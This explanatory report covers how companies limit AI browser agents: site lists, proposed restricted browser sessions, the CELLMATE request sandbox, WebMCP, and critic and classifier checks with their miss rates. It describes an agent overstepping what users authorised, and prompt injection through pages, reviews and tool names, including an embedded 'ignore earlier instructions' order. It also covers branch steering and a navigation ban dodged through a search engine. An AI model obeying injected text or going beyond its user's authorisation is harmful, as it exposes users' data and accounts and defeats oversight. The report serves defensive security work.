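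Chrome's paid Premium version can also inspect data that an agent tries to move. Berschadski says its data-loss rules apply to agents as they do to employees, and that an agent cannot reach data its user isn't authorised to see. A hijacked agent can still do harm with the access its user has. Allowing and blocking addresses is more useful here because it can give the agent less access than the employee has.

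Claude in Chrome is on by default for Team plans, and for Enterprise plans unless the company has already turned it off. In organisations that have enabled Anthropic's settings for the US health privacy law, it stays off until an owner turns it on. Owners can list the sites Claude may use and the sites it may never use. The same lists cover the extension and the separate browser in Claude's desktop application. If an employee types a blocked address into that browser, the page opens with a warning banner and Claude's tools stop working there, but the employee can still do the work by hand.

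Anthropic recommends starting with a short list of permitted sites and adding to it over time. This is safer than listing only forbidden sites, because nobody can list every site that might be hostile. Administrators should also consider how the permitted sites could be used together. A payroll system and a public forum may each be acceptable on their own, but an agent that can use both could post salaries on the forum.

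These lists belong to the company's Claude account, so an employee who signs in to the extension with a personal account might avoid them. Anthropic provides a Chrome policy, forceLoginOrgUUID, that limits which organisation the extension can be used with.

Digital Matters reports that administrators of Enterprise and education plans can set rules for which sites the ChatGPT extension may use, and users cannot override them. For other plans, it recommends Chrome's extension policy, which can keep the extension away from chosen sites such as payroll and payment systems. ChatGPT's site rules do not apply when it operates a browser through Computer Use, a feature that controls programs on the computer without going through the extension. A company that wants to keep ChatGPT off its payroll site therefore has to restrict Computer Use as well as the extension.

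Comet accepts more than 500 of the policies that companies already use for Chromium browsers. Morales explains in *Comet Policies and Controls* that an administrator can reuse a set of Chrome policies by changing the product name in the configuration. The policies can allow or block websites and extensions, but Chromium's general site rules apply to the whole browser, so if an administrator blocks a bank's website to keep the agent out, employees can't open it in Comet either. Edge, which is also built on Chromium, has similar site and extension policies with the same drawback.

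| Product | How to turn the feature off | Site rules |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome with Gemini | Separate policies for the assistant and auto browse | Allowed and blocked addresses for auto browse |
| Claude in Chrome | A switch for the organisation, and by role on some Enterprise plans | Allowed and blocked sites for Claude |
| ChatGPT extension | Chrome's extension policy | Rules on Enterprise and education plans, which do not cover Computer Use |
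| Comet | Block the browser from company computers | General Chromium rules, which also apply to the employee |

A company that has chosen only one agent still needs a list of permitted extensions. The list keeps out other AI extensions and reduces the risk of attacks like BragJack, in which an ordinary-looking extension took over the browser's own assistant.

### Whether to block AI browsers altogether

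In December 2025 the research firm Gartner advised companies to block all AI browsers for now, in a note titled *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*. Its analysts argued that the browsers' default settings put user experience ahead of security. They warned that the browsers could send sensitive page content to the vendor's servers, that hostile pages could hijack the agents, and that agents could make costly mistakes even without an attacker.

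The advice was reasonable when Gartner gave it. Google had only just described its origin sets and had released the simpler version, and auto browse had not reached business users. A company that blocked the products gave up a new convenience to avoid a risk that nobody could measure well.

Google's Berschadski takes a different view, calling the browser "one of the easiest and safest places for employees and agents to collaborate" because it can apply a company's existing identity and data rules. Google sells those controls, so its opinion is not independent. But the point has some merit, since a company can set rules more easily for an agent in a managed browser than for one an employee runs on a personal laptop.

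The larger difficulty with a ban is deciding what to ban, because a ban on AI browsers alone would miss extensions and built-in features. A company that blocked only dedicated AI browsers in December 2025 would have kept out ChatGPT Atlas, but not the OpenAI extension that now controls tabs in ordinary Chrome. Digital Matters reports that the extension also works in Edge, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi, and that its store page showed seven million users in October 2026.

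Companies that can't manage extensions or maintain a list of sites should still turn these features off. Other companies do better to block agents by default and allow them on a few sites for tasks that need them. This protects the payroll system about as well as a complete ban, if the rules cover every way an agent can reach it. It also gives employees a permitted agent, so they have less reason to use one the company can't control.

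### A proposal for programs that drive the browser

Most of these controls apply to only one vendor's agent, so a program that drives the browser from outside may have no site limits. Such a program can connect through W3C's *WebDriver BiDi*, a standard for controlling browsers remotely. Developers designed it for automated software tests, where the person running the test usually controls both the program and the browser. They therefore treated the program as fully trusted.

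In November 2026 Google engineers working on Chromium proposed adding permissions to the standard. According to Europa Press' *Google propone un sistema de permisos en Chrome para restringir las acciones* (2026), a Spanish news report that quotes the project's documents, the engineers want to introduce a "restricted session", in which an agent would start with only default permissions and have to request any others it needed.

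The browser would keep an access control list for the session, with three kinds of limit:

- the origins the agent may visit
- the commands it may send, such as those for clicking or typing
- the events it may receive, which are the browser's reports of what is happening in its pages

Limits on events matter because an agent can learn private information without giving a command. In WebDriver BiDi, for example, an event that reports a network request can include the request's cookies. An agent that received such events could obtain a login even if it was not allowed to click anything.

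The permissions could apply to the whole session or only to certain tabs. IT之家's *谷歌拟给浏览器AI加道“权限锁”* (2026), a Chinese report on the proposal, gives the example of a user who lets an agent browse a shop but bars it from an outside payment site. The agent could fill the basket, but the user would have to make the payment.

The browser could also mark the tabs that an AI agent was controlling and let the user revoke a permission, pause the session or stop the agent while it worked. Chrome's current approval for remote debugging is much cruder because it covers every tab at once.

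The proposal is at an early stage, and Google has not decided whether to include it in Chrome. Harrelson (2023) announced the process for such changes in *PSA*. Engineers publish an "Intent to Prototype" and later need an "Intent to Ship". Google hopes other browsers will adopt the mechanism too, which would give developers one permission system to support and examiners one to test.

Even if browsers adopt restricted sessions, they will protect users only from agents that connect through them. Many existing tools use the Chrome DevTools Protocol, and a program that can still open an unrestricted connection doesn't need to request permissions. Browser makers would have to block agents from using the older types of connection or put similar limits on those connections, without breaking the software tests that depend on full access.

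The engineers also acknowledge that if a user allows an agent to click on a page, the browser can't distinguish an ordinary button from one that deletes data. An agent with permission to sort a mailbox could therefore empty it. CELLMATE avoids this problem by checking requests instead of clicks.

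## Limiting what the agent may do on a website

In webmail, a click at the same point on the screen may open a message or delete it, depending on the open page, the window size and the button layout. Meng and colleagues give the example of a rule that lets an agent click only at position (246, 1023). Nobody could tell from that rule whether the user's mail was safe.

People want rules about consequences, such as "don't delete my mail", but the software that drives the browser works with clicks and keystrokes. Security researchers call this mismatch a semantic gap. Phones largely avoid the problem because apps must go through the operating system to use the camera or contacts, and the system can require permission for each. A browser agent operates a page much as a person does, without making such requests.

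### Why banning navigation failed

The attack on OpenAI's Operator relied on sending the agent to Hacker News, so Meng and colleagues first tried barring browser-use, an open-source agent, from opening that site. The agent searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result, reaching the same page with the same login without using the forbidden command.

A longer list of forbidden actions would not help much, because an agent can reach most pages in too many ways to list. Chrome's Agent Origin Sets apply however the agent reaches a site, but they can't allow it to post comments on a site while forbidding it to delete things there.

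Another weakness of rules that depend on what a button looks like is that the attacker may control the page. A hostile page can swap one button for another after the agent looks but before it clicks. It can also arrange its buttons so that an ordinary-looking step triggers an action the user never wanted.

### From clicks to requests

CELLMATE, a sandbox that Meng and colleagues built at UC San Diego with AI Sequrity, applies its rules later, when the browser contacts the website. Clicking "delete" changes a mailbox only once the browser sends an HTTP request to the mail provider's server. Each request has an address and a method, usually GET to fetch something or POST to submit something. On GitLab, a service for storing and sharing code, a POST request to the address for SSH keys adds a new key to the user's account, and anyone who holds that key can access the user's code. The request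 does this regardless of the position or label of the button that triggered it.

Someone still has to record what each request means. The researchers propose that websites publish an agent sitemap, a file that lists every request with consequences for security. Each entry describes how to recognise the request, names the action and explains it in plain language. It can also specify a value that a rule might need, such as the price of an order, and where to find it. The researchers wrote these example entries for Amazon:

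| Request | Name of the action | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| GET, cart page | ViewCart | Allow |
| POST, cart | UpdateCart | Allow |
| POST, last step of checkout | PlaceOrder | Allow if the total is within a limit |

A policy can allow an action, deny it or allow it only under a certain condition. Because policies refer to actions by name, a company can forbid PlaceOrder without knowing which address Amazon uses for it. The website's developers would supply a set of ready-made policies, though a company's administrators or a trusted outside group could write them instead.

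CELLMATE then turns the user's request into permissions:

1. A language model reads the task and lists the websites it names. "Purchase a coffee maker on Amazon" gives amazon.com. "Purchase a coffee maker" names no site, so CELLMATE grants no access.
2. For each site, the model reads the task and the available policies, and picks the smallest set that would let the agent finish. It also fills in values such as a spending limit.
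3. The user sees the chosen policies in a dialog and can change them.
4. A Chrome extension checks every request from the agent's session against the approved policies. The permissions stay fixed until the user changes them.

The model that picks the policies never receives web page content, so hostile text on a page can't make it grant more access. It does receive the policies' descriptions, and the researchers assume that whoever wrote them is honest.

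Pages also load pictures and other material from outside servers, so each site's policy lists the servers it permits. The Amazon example permits Amazon's advertising servers. An agent under this policy could still read a hostile advertisement, so the protection would come from blocking the actions in the advertisement's instructions.

The researchers put the checks in an extension, which is easy to install, but another extension might interfere with the requests. Given BragJack and ClaudeBleed, that is a serious weakness in a browser where users can install any extension they like. The researchers could instead have put the checks in the network or in the browser's own code. Network checks are coarser and may affect other programs, while changing the browser requires its maker's help or a custom version.

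### A purchase limit of $50

Suppose a user asks an agent to look at their Amazon cart and place the order if the total is under $50. The model picks two policies, one for viewing the cart and one for buying up to a maximum amount, and sets that maximum to $50.

The extension can't take the total from the order request, because Amazon shows it only on the page. The extension therefore runs a small script in the checkout page, which reads the total from the place that the sitemap specifies. By the time the browser sends the order, the checkout page has gone, so the extension keeps the last total it saw. When the order request appears, ordinary code compares the two numbers and lets the request through if

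total ≤ 50.

This check is deterministic, so it applies the same limit even if the agent reads on a page that today's limit is $500. But a policy can easily differ from what the user said. This one allows an order for exactly $50, although the user asked for less than $50.

The check can fail if the total it reads is out of date or is the wrong number. If the agent changes the quantity of a $30 item from one to two, the page may still show $30 for a moment, and a $60 order sent then would pass the check as $30. Amazon prevents this by disabling its checkout button until the total is up to date. For other sites, the researchers added a program that slows the agent down between actions, which they describe as an interim measure. The sitemap in their example finds the total by its position in a list, so a redesign of the page could break the rule. They recommend that developers give the total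 a permanent label instead.

Even with a correct total, the agent could place two $49 orders and spend $98, because the basic rule limits the cost of each order but not the number of orders. CELLMATE therefore has an optional counter that records how many matching requests the agent has sent. If the user sets the limit to one, they can lose at most $50.

A counter is a rough substitute for a budget. A user who wants two orders totaling less than $50 would have to set it to two, which allows up to $100. Because it counts requests, a declined card might use up the allowance before the user has bought anything. A running total of spending would match the user's wishes better.

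No price limit controls what the agent buys. The rule would pass a $45 gift card as readily as a $45 coffee maker.

### What the evaluation measured

The researchers tested how well language models choose policies on 209 tasks, of which 149 involved shops, 36 travel sites and 24 code-hosting sites. Two people worked out the smallest correct set of policies for each task. The models had to match that set exactly and fill in any values correctly, such as a price or quantity.

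| Model | Correct policies | Correct policies and values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 201 of 209 (96%) | 32 of 37 (86%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 204 of 209 (98%) | 31 of 37 (84%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 207 of 209 (99%) | 36 of 37 (97%) |

GPT-5.1 had the lowest score for choosing policies in any category, 94.4 per cent on travel tasks. All three models are about a year old, and newer ones would probably do better.

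These scores apply to clear requests, because the researchers took their tasks from WebBench, an existing collection, and rewrote the vague ones. In one original task, the agent had to put a striped top from the shop Shein in the cart and note the final price. The rewritten task specified the brand and size, and the agent had to check out if the total was below $50. Everyday requests are often more like the original.

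Some mistakes only inconvenience the user. A model asked to create a board on Shein and then rename it left out the permission to rename, so the agent would have stopped halfway. Other mistakes grant access that the task doesn't need. A model asked to add a sofa under $300 to a wishlist at John Lewis chose the permission to add items to the shopping cart. The models also left out values, often omitting the quantity when a task said to add a hair dryer and then change the number to three. The confirmation dialog gives the user a chance to catch such errors, but the researchers did not test how often people would.

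In a separate test of naming the right websites, GPT-5.1 got 14 of 205 single-site tasks wrong, mostly by leaving out a site the agent needed. When the task named no website, the models sometimes guessed one from a brand, such as sony.com for a question about a Sony television.

To test enforcement, the researchers gave CELLMATE two harmless GitLab tasks from the WASP benchmark, commenting on an issue and upvoting it. The model correctly chose only the permission to read and write issues. CELLMATE then blocked all 12 of the researchers' scripted attacks.

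This is good evidence that the extension stops what a policy forbids, but much weaker evidence about attacks in general, because every script attempted something outside the policy. The researchers left out WASP's attacks on Reddit, which mostly try to get the agent to post phishing or abusive comments. A policy that lets the agent comment would allow those. The evaluation also didn't include an attack on the $50 limit, so the counter and the reading of totals have not been tested against an attacker.

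CELLMATE added roughly a tenth to a fifth of a second to each page load on GitLab. Eleven page loads took an average of 13.93 seconds without it, 14.94 seconds with a sitemap of 100 entries and 16.02 seconds with 300, an increase of 7.25 to 15 per cent. An agent usually spends longer than this waiting for its model to generate the next action.

### Traffic and websites that CELLMATE does not cover

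Some websites do part of their work through WebSockets, connections that stay open so the browser and server can exchange messages at any time. They are common on pages that update live, and the messages often have a format that only the site's own developers understand. CELLMATE doesn't interpret these messages, so an agent might change something over an open WebSocket even if a policy forbids the same change by HTTP request.

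A bigger gap is that practically no sites have a sitemap yet. Without one, a site has no named actions for a detailed policy to cover, so the user can only decide whether to let the agent use the site.

An incomplete sitemap may be worse, because the user could believe the site is covered. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that CELLMATE then "falls back to the status quo". If a shop's developers forgot to list a separate address for one-click purchases, the $50 rule would not apply there. An auditor can look for omissions by performing every important action by hand, recording the requests with the browser's developer tools, and comparing them with the sitemap.

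CELLMATE also handles one task at a time. Users often add requests during a conversation, and the researchers have left open how permissions should then grow or shrink.

### Letting the website name its own tools

WebMCP, the proposed standard for website tools, could also close the gap, because an agent that calls a named tool doesn't have to click. *Intent to Prototype* (Bokan, 2025) announced Google's first version, then called Script Tools, in July 2025. It explained that programs had to simulate a user's input because web pages offered them nothing more direct. Microsoft's Edge engineers had a similar idea and joined the work. WebMCP takes the idea of a tool from the Model Context Protocol but is otherwise unrelated to it.

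A developer declares a tool with a few lines of JavaScript that give its name, a description, the inputs it accepts and the code to run. *Imperative API* (Klepper and Beaufort, 2026) gives the example of an airline that offers a tool called book_flight, which takes a flight identifier and the number of passengers. An agent that opens the airline's page finds the tool in a list and calls it with those two values. For a simple form, the developer can skip the JavaScript and add a tool name and description to the form's HTML, as InfoQ shows with a flight search.

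The developer can attach hints to a tool. One marks the tool as read-only, and another indicates that its output may contain text from strangers, such as reviews. A third marks actions that are serious or hard to reverse, such as transferring money, so that the browser or agent can ask the user first. All three are off by default. If a bank's developer forgets the third hint on a payment tool, an agent that relies on the hint will get no warning.

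Named tools make rules easier to write. A rule such as "never call delete_project" is about a consequence, and ordinary code can apply it. But WebMCP adds tools to a page without removing the buttons, so an agent that may not call delete_project can still look for the delete button and click it. Preventing the deletion therefore also requires a separate control on clicks.

The tool's name may also be false. *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics*, on hidde.blog, reproduces a passage in which Apple's WebKit team, which develops Safari's engine, quotes the draft specification as giving "no guarantee that a WebMCP tool's declared intent matches its actual behavior". A dishonest shop could offer a tool called view_cart that places an order. Checking the requests behind the tool could expose this if the site's sitemap were honest, but the shop would write the sitemap too.

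Named tools also don't automatically support a spending limit. The book_flight tool in the example takes no price, so software that looked only at the call couldn't tell a $90 booking from a $900 one. The airline would have to include the price, and the agent's software would have to compare it with the user's limit.

Even an accurate tool can do the wrong thing. InfoQ points out that an agent with a refund tool can issue the wrong refund without any technical fault if the company's refund policy is out of date.

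### Tools that carry hostile instructions

An agent chooses a tool by reading the tool's name and description, so an attacker can also put instructions there. Chrome for Developers (2026), Google's documentation site, warns people who build agents about two kinds of attack.

Google uses the term "malicious manifest" for an attack that hides instructions in a tool's name, inputs or description. Microsoft's slides *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* (Huang, 2025) give the example of a weather tool whose name includes an order to ignore earlier instructions and supply the user's location. The agent can be attacked without calling the tool, because it reads the name while deciding what to call.

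The other kind, contaminated output, can happen on an honest site. For example, a shop's tool might return customer reviews, one of which contains an attacker's instructions. This is the same attack as in the supermarket example, except that the review reaches the model through a tool instead of the page.

Google suggests several defences. Ordinary code can apply some of them, such as rejecting any tool response above a set length and limiting the agent to sites that the task needs. Google also recommends marking tool output as untrusted, either by putting tags around it or by converting it to Base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and a few symbols. An attacker who guesses the closing tag can write text that seems to come from outside the marked area. Base64 prevents this but makes the text about a third longer. Google classes both kinds of marking as probabilistic because the model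 still reads the attacker's words, and the protection depends on the model following an instruction not to obey them.

A page can also change its tools while it is open. *Known Security Issues With WebMCP*, notes from an earlier project, MCP-B, warned that a harmful tool might appear after the agent had connected, and recommended alerting the user to new tools. WebMCP now sends a signal when the list of tools changes, so an agent's developer can build such an alert.

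An auditor should therefore list a site's tools several times, for example on arrival, after logging in and with something in the cart. Chrome's developer tools can show the registered tools, run them and log an agent's calls, according to Chromium, the project behind Chrome's code. It is worth using test data to call every tool marked read-only and checking that nothing on the account has changed.

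Tools in embedded frames have tighter controls. A frame from another site can't register tools unless the outer page allows it, and other sites can't see or use a page's tools by default. Chrome for Developers (2026) advises website developers to share a tool only with sites they would trust with the same data or power. But these controls apply between websites and don't restrict the agent the user has chosen.

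### Where WebMCP stands

Google announced a public trial of WebMCP on 19 May 2026, according to PPC Land's *Chrome 149 origin trial puts WebMCP in developers hands at last* (2026). In this origin trial, Chrome turns the feature on for websites that sign up. Chromium scheduled the trial for versions 149 to 156 and estimated that WebMCP would become generally available in version 157. The Chrome for Developers (2026) overview, updated on 7 October, still described WebMCP as a trial and subject to change. Microsoft's *WebMCP* lists a separate trial for Edge that was due to expire on 17 November 2026.

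The *WebMCP* draft comes from a W3C discussion group, the Web Machine Learning Community Group, and states that it is neither a W3C standard nor on the way to becoming one. Browser makers disagree about it. Grigsby (2026), in *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users*, reports that the Safari team formally opposed WebMCP in June. The team would rather websites improved the labels and structure of their pages, which would also help people who use screen readers. Mozilla has shown interest and was preparing a new position in October.

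The W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG), which reviews proposals for their effect on the web as a whole, has been reviewing WebMCP since June. According to the public record of the review, W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026), the group had not reached consensus by 26 October. It saw value in the idea but worried that users might not know which tools a page offers without asking the agent. TAG member Marcos Cáceres said in September that the permission layer was still missing and that the designers knew this.

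Whether WebMCP should have to supply that layer is disputed. Dominic Farolino, a Google engineer who works on the proposal, told the group that agents already use websites and mix up data from different ones, with or without WebMCP. He argued that no interface inside a page can stop an agent from reading the user's mail and typing it into the wrong site. Matthew Atkinson, one of the reviewers, agreed but said that making agents an official part of the web without solving these problems would leave users worse off. Farolino is right that the limits can't be in the page, since whoever controls a hostile page would not enforce limits on an agent they wanted to misuse. Someone therefore has to build the limits into the browser or the agent, but WebMCP's release schedule doesn't depend on anyone having done so.

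Companies have started using WebMCP anyway. Shopify announced in August, in *WebMCP support for Liquid and Hydrogen storefronts* (2026), that tools for searching, managing the cart and going to checkout were live on every shop built with Liquid, its main storefront system. The agent works in the shopper's live session. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* explains how ChatGPT uses such tools in its built-in browser.

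Farolino reported in August that pages had registered tools written in JavaScript about 172 million times during Chrome's trial, and tools made from forms about 20,000 times. A page normally registers its tools each time it loads, so the larger figure probably reflects the traffic of a few big sites more than the number of developers.

### Comparison with limited access tokens

Online services can already give a program part of a user's access through OAuth. The user approves a list of permissions called scopes, such as reading a calendar, and the service issues the program a token that works only for those. A program with a token for reading the calendar can't delete an event, because the service's server refuses the request. This holds even if an attacker has taken over the program and the computer it runs on.

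A browser agent normally has the user's full login. *Known Security Issues With WebMCP* notes that with ordinary MCP the user grants OAuth scopes, whereas in the browser version the website decides what to expose. It recommends letting users give an agent less access than they have themselves.

| | CELLMATE | WebMCP | OAuth scopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who names the actions | The website or a trusted third party | The website | The service |
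| Who grants permission | A model suggests and the user confirms | Depends on the agent | The user |
| Where the limit applies | In the browser | In the agent's software, if at all | On the service's server |
| Can it set a $50 limit? | Yes | Only if the agent can see and check the price | Not with ordinary scopes |
| Can the agent get round it by clicking? | Not if the sitemap is complete | Yes | Yes, if it also has a logged-in browser |

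OAuth offers the strongest enforcement of the three, but its scopes usually cover broad kinds of action, and it works only where a service has an API. It also doesn't help if the same agent can open the service in a logged-in tab. For example, if a user gives an assistant a read-only token for a calendar but also lets it control their everyday browser profile, the assistant can still delete events.

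### Who would do the work

CELLMATE needs a sitemap for every website, and Meng and colleagues expect each site's developers to write it. They compare the effort to writing documentation for programmers. For GitLab, they wrote a sitemap by hand that covers 51 project functions, using the list in GitLab's source code that matches each address to the code that handles it. GitLab documents about 190 functions in total for use by programs, and the sitemap needs revising whenever one of them changes in a way that matters.

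If a site's developers won't do this, the researchers suggest that outsiders could, as the maintainers of EasyList do for ad blockers. Mistakes would do more harm than in an ad blocker's list, however, because a missing entry in a sitemap might let through a deletion rather than an advertisement. Outsiders also can't usually see a website's source code, so they would have to discover its requests by using the site.

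WebMCP also takes work. The Chromium project acknowledges that developers may have to duplicate functions already on their pages, though it hopes that most tools will be thin layers over existing code. But developers benefit because agents can use the site faster and more cheaply, which may mean more sales for a shop. A sitemap, by contrast, mainly prevents harm, which may fall on the customer rather than the site's owner.

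Meng and colleagues doubted that websites would soon offer tools through MCP, noting that encrypted connections took about two decades to reach most of the web. Shopify's launch suggests that adoption can be faster when one company runs the software behind many sites, since its merchants had nothing to install. Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites* reports that Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, released a preview the next day that adds WebMCP from its own network. The same companies would be well placed to publish sitemaps, because shops that share software also share most of their requests. The researchers have similarly proposed generating sitemaps automatically for each popular system for building websites.

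A company that wants an agent to work in one or two of its own applications doesn't have to wait for this. Its developers know what the requests mean and can write the sitemap themselves, and CELLMATE's code is public. Because CELLMATE is a research prototype, they should run their own version of the 12 attacks before relying on it. For an outside service that offers suitable OAuth scopes, giving the agent a limited token and keeping it logged out of the website is simpler.

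## Checking and approving each action before it happens

An agent can stay within every limit on websites and actions and still do the wrong thing, such as sending an email to the wrong person. Browser products therefore add checks just before an action takes effect. A second model compares the action with the user's request, a classifier searches the page for injected instructions, or the browser asks the user to approve it.

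Each check combines ordinary code with a judgement that can be wrong. Code can guarantee that no action runs until a second model has reviewed it, but that model can be wrong. Code can also stop the agent at every address on a list of banks, but a person, who can also make mistakes, then decides whether it should continue. An auditor needs only a few trials to see whether the browser always triggers a review, but many more to measure how often the reviewer is wrong.

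### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

Chrome's planning model reads web pages, so a page can hijack it. The User Alignment Critic is a separate model, also built with Gemini, that reviews what the planner proposes. Parker describes the cycle:

1. The planner reads the page and proposes an action.
2. The critic receives metadata about the action, without the unfiltered content of the page.
3. The critic judges whether the action serves the user's stated goal, and approves or rejects it.
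4. Chrome performs an approved action. After a rejection, the critic sends feedback and the planner tries something else.
5. If the critic keeps rejecting its proposals, the planner can hand control back to the user.

Parker says the critic "cannot be poisoned directly from the web", but it may still be poisoned indirectly, because the proposal it reviews comes from a planner that has read the page. Parker doesn't list what the metadata contains. If it includes the text that the agent is about to type, a hijacked planner can pass an attacker's words to the critic. Without that text, the critic can't tell whether the agent is typing a delivery address or a password.

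Google has published no figures for how often the critic misses a bad action or rejects a good one. Berschadski wrote in August 2026 that the critic vetoes a hijacked action "instantly", but gave no test results. Outsiders would struggle to measure these error rates, because an agent may ignore a hostile page even when the critic does nothing.

### The dual-model pattern and CaMeL

Google says two earlier designs partly inspired the critic. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing an assistant between two models. A privileged model takes the user's instructions and can use tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them.

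Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch the email, which the controller stores as $VAR1. The quarantined model summarises $VAR1, and the controller stores the summary as $VAR2. The privileged model then sends a command to display $VAR2. This model has the tools but receives only the variable names, so instructions hidden in the email never reach it.

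*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains a gap that Google DeepMind researchers found in this pattern. For example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can't add a step to the plan, but can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, so the assistant sends the document to the attacker.

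DeepMind's system, CaMeL, closes this gap by turning the request into a short program and tracking where each value came from. The software that runs the program tags the notes as untrusted, and the address it extracts from them inherits the tag. A rule can then allow mail to go out without an approval prompt only if the recipient is trusted. The DeepMind researchers acknowledge that writing and maintaining such rules is a burden.

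Tags don't stop every leak. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) uses machine-checked proofs to compare several designs. Without tags, the quarantined model can quote private notes in a reply that the plan then sends. In the tagged example, nothing gets out, whatever the quarantined model does. But the leak returns if the plan sends a 1 for one answer from the quarantined model and a 0 for another, because the number reveals the answer even though it isn't private itself.

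CaMeL is also hard to use in a browser, because the planner has to write the whole plan before anything reads the page. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted it to agents that work through a screen. Their plans averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with five for the text-based tasks on which DeepMind tested CaMeL, and about half of each plan was fallbacks that a given run never used. On a benchmark of computer tasks, the agent kept at most 57 per cent of leading models' performance.

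An attacker could still mislead an agent that follows a plan. The plans included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so Foerster and colleagues put a fake notice inside an advertisement, and clicking it led to the attacker's site. They call this branch steering, because the attacker chooses among steps already in the plan. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) reports that such attacks succeeded 87.8 per cent of the time against this design, almost as often as against an ordinary agent. When the researchers also fixed in advance which destinations and values each branch could use, the rate fell to zero and the agent kept 97 per cent of its ability to do ordinary tasks. They measured this on their own benchmark, so the results need independent testing.

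Chrome's critic lacks CaMeL's main guarantee, which is that a page can't add a step to the plan. A page can make Chrome's planner propose any action, and the user's safety then depends on the critic rejecting harmful actions and on other layers such as Agent Origin Sets. Parker also describes nothing like CaMeL's tags, so the critic may have no way to tell whether a recipient's address came from the user or from a stranger's page. In exchange, auto browse can respond to pages that nobody anticipated, and users don't have to write rules. That is a reasonable choice for a consumer product, but an auditor should not assume that the critic provides CaMeL's guarantees.

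### A harmful action that fits the request

The critic checks whether an action serves the user's goal, so harmful actions that also serve that goal are the hardest for it to catch. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then proposes sending to the auditor.

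The recipient is correct and the task calls for sending a file, so a critic that receives only a description of this step has no reason to reject it. The critic might have caught the problem earlier, when the agent copied the rows, but only if the description had identified which rows.

The same thing can happen without an attacker. *SEAM* (2026) gave agents tasks that were harmful because of a fact on another page. When that fact was in an email off the agent's path, a DeepSeek model opened the email in 48 per cent of runs. It took the harmful action in 14 per cent of the runs where it opened the email and 88 per cent of the runs where it didn't. A critic that doesn't see page content is in much the same position as the agent that never opened the email. More context isn't a complete remedy, since many agents in the experiments reached the page with the decisive fact and still took the harmful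 action.

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports Anthropic's tests of a similar check in its coding agent, Claude Code. A classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or anything the agent has read. The classifier blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent.

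In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Chrome's critic has to make the same kind of judgement when a user says "sort out my inbox" and the agent proposes deleting 400 messages.

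Hossain and colleagues tracked the data instead. Their monitor records which files the agent derived from which sources, and it treats missing evidence as "unknown" rather than safe. It detected 89.2 per cent of 120 violations. When the monitor could also block actions, the share of violations that one agent carried out fell from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent. This would be harder in a browser, because an agent can read a number on one page and retype it on another without creating a file to track.

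### Classifiers that look for injected instructions

A classifier can also check the page itself for attacks. Chrome runs one on every page the agent reads, at the same time as the planner, and blocks actions based on content the classifier labels a deliberate attack. Parker admits that the classifier can't flag everything, and Google hasn't published its detection rate or false-alarm rate.

Perplexity uses a classifier called BrowseSafe in Comet. On Perplexity's own benchmark, BrowseSafe detected 84 per cent of the attacked pages and correctly passed about 98 per cent of the clean ones. The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes* reports the average of these two rates, 91 per cent, as the detection rate. Researchers at the security company Lasso told eSecurity Planet, in *Red-Teaming BrowseSafe Exposes AI Browser Guardrail Gaps*, that 36 per cent of their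 attempts got past BrowseSafe, compared with the 16 per cent of attacked pages it missed on the benchmark. They said they succeeded within hours using standard techniques.

Claude in Chrome uses probes to scan what Claude reads and another classifier to check each action before it runs. When a probe finds a likely attack, Claude gets a warning to treat the content with suspicion, so the protection still depends on Claude heeding it.

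The November 2025 probes did little against strong attacks. In Anthropic's current test, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 17.6 per cent of the time without the probes and 16.7 per cent with them. The probes had looked far more effective in the older test, where the improved safeguards brought the rate down to 1.4 per cent. In the current test, no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 with newer probes and the action classifier, and only 3.8 per cent succeeded without them. Anthropic doesn't report how much each safeguard contributed, but most of the improvement since Opus 4.5 came from the model.

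The action classifier in the browser can see the latest screenshot, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, whereas Claude Code's cannot. The screenshot gives the browser classifier context that Chrome's critic lacks, but it also exposes the classifier to text and images that an attacker may control.

Claude Code's classifier has been tested the most, and its error rate varies widely between tests. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside study by researchers in Hong Kong and Zurich, who used deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cancelling a job without saying which one. The system missed 115 of the 142 actions it should have stopped. Some of these probably never reached the classifier, because Claude Code lets the agent edit a project's files without a check. In a later study, reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default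 in Claude Code* (2026), the system missed 11 per cent of clearly dangerous commands.

| Check | Bad cases in the test | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome's critic and classifier | No published test | – | – |
| BrowseSafe | Attacked web pages | 16% | About 2% |
| Claude Code's classifier | 52 real unauthorised actions | 17% | 0.4% |
| Claude Code's classifier | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% | 0.4% |
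| Claude Code's classifier, outside test | 142 actions after ambiguous requests | 81% | 19.8% |
| Claude Code's classifier, August 2026 | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% | Not given |

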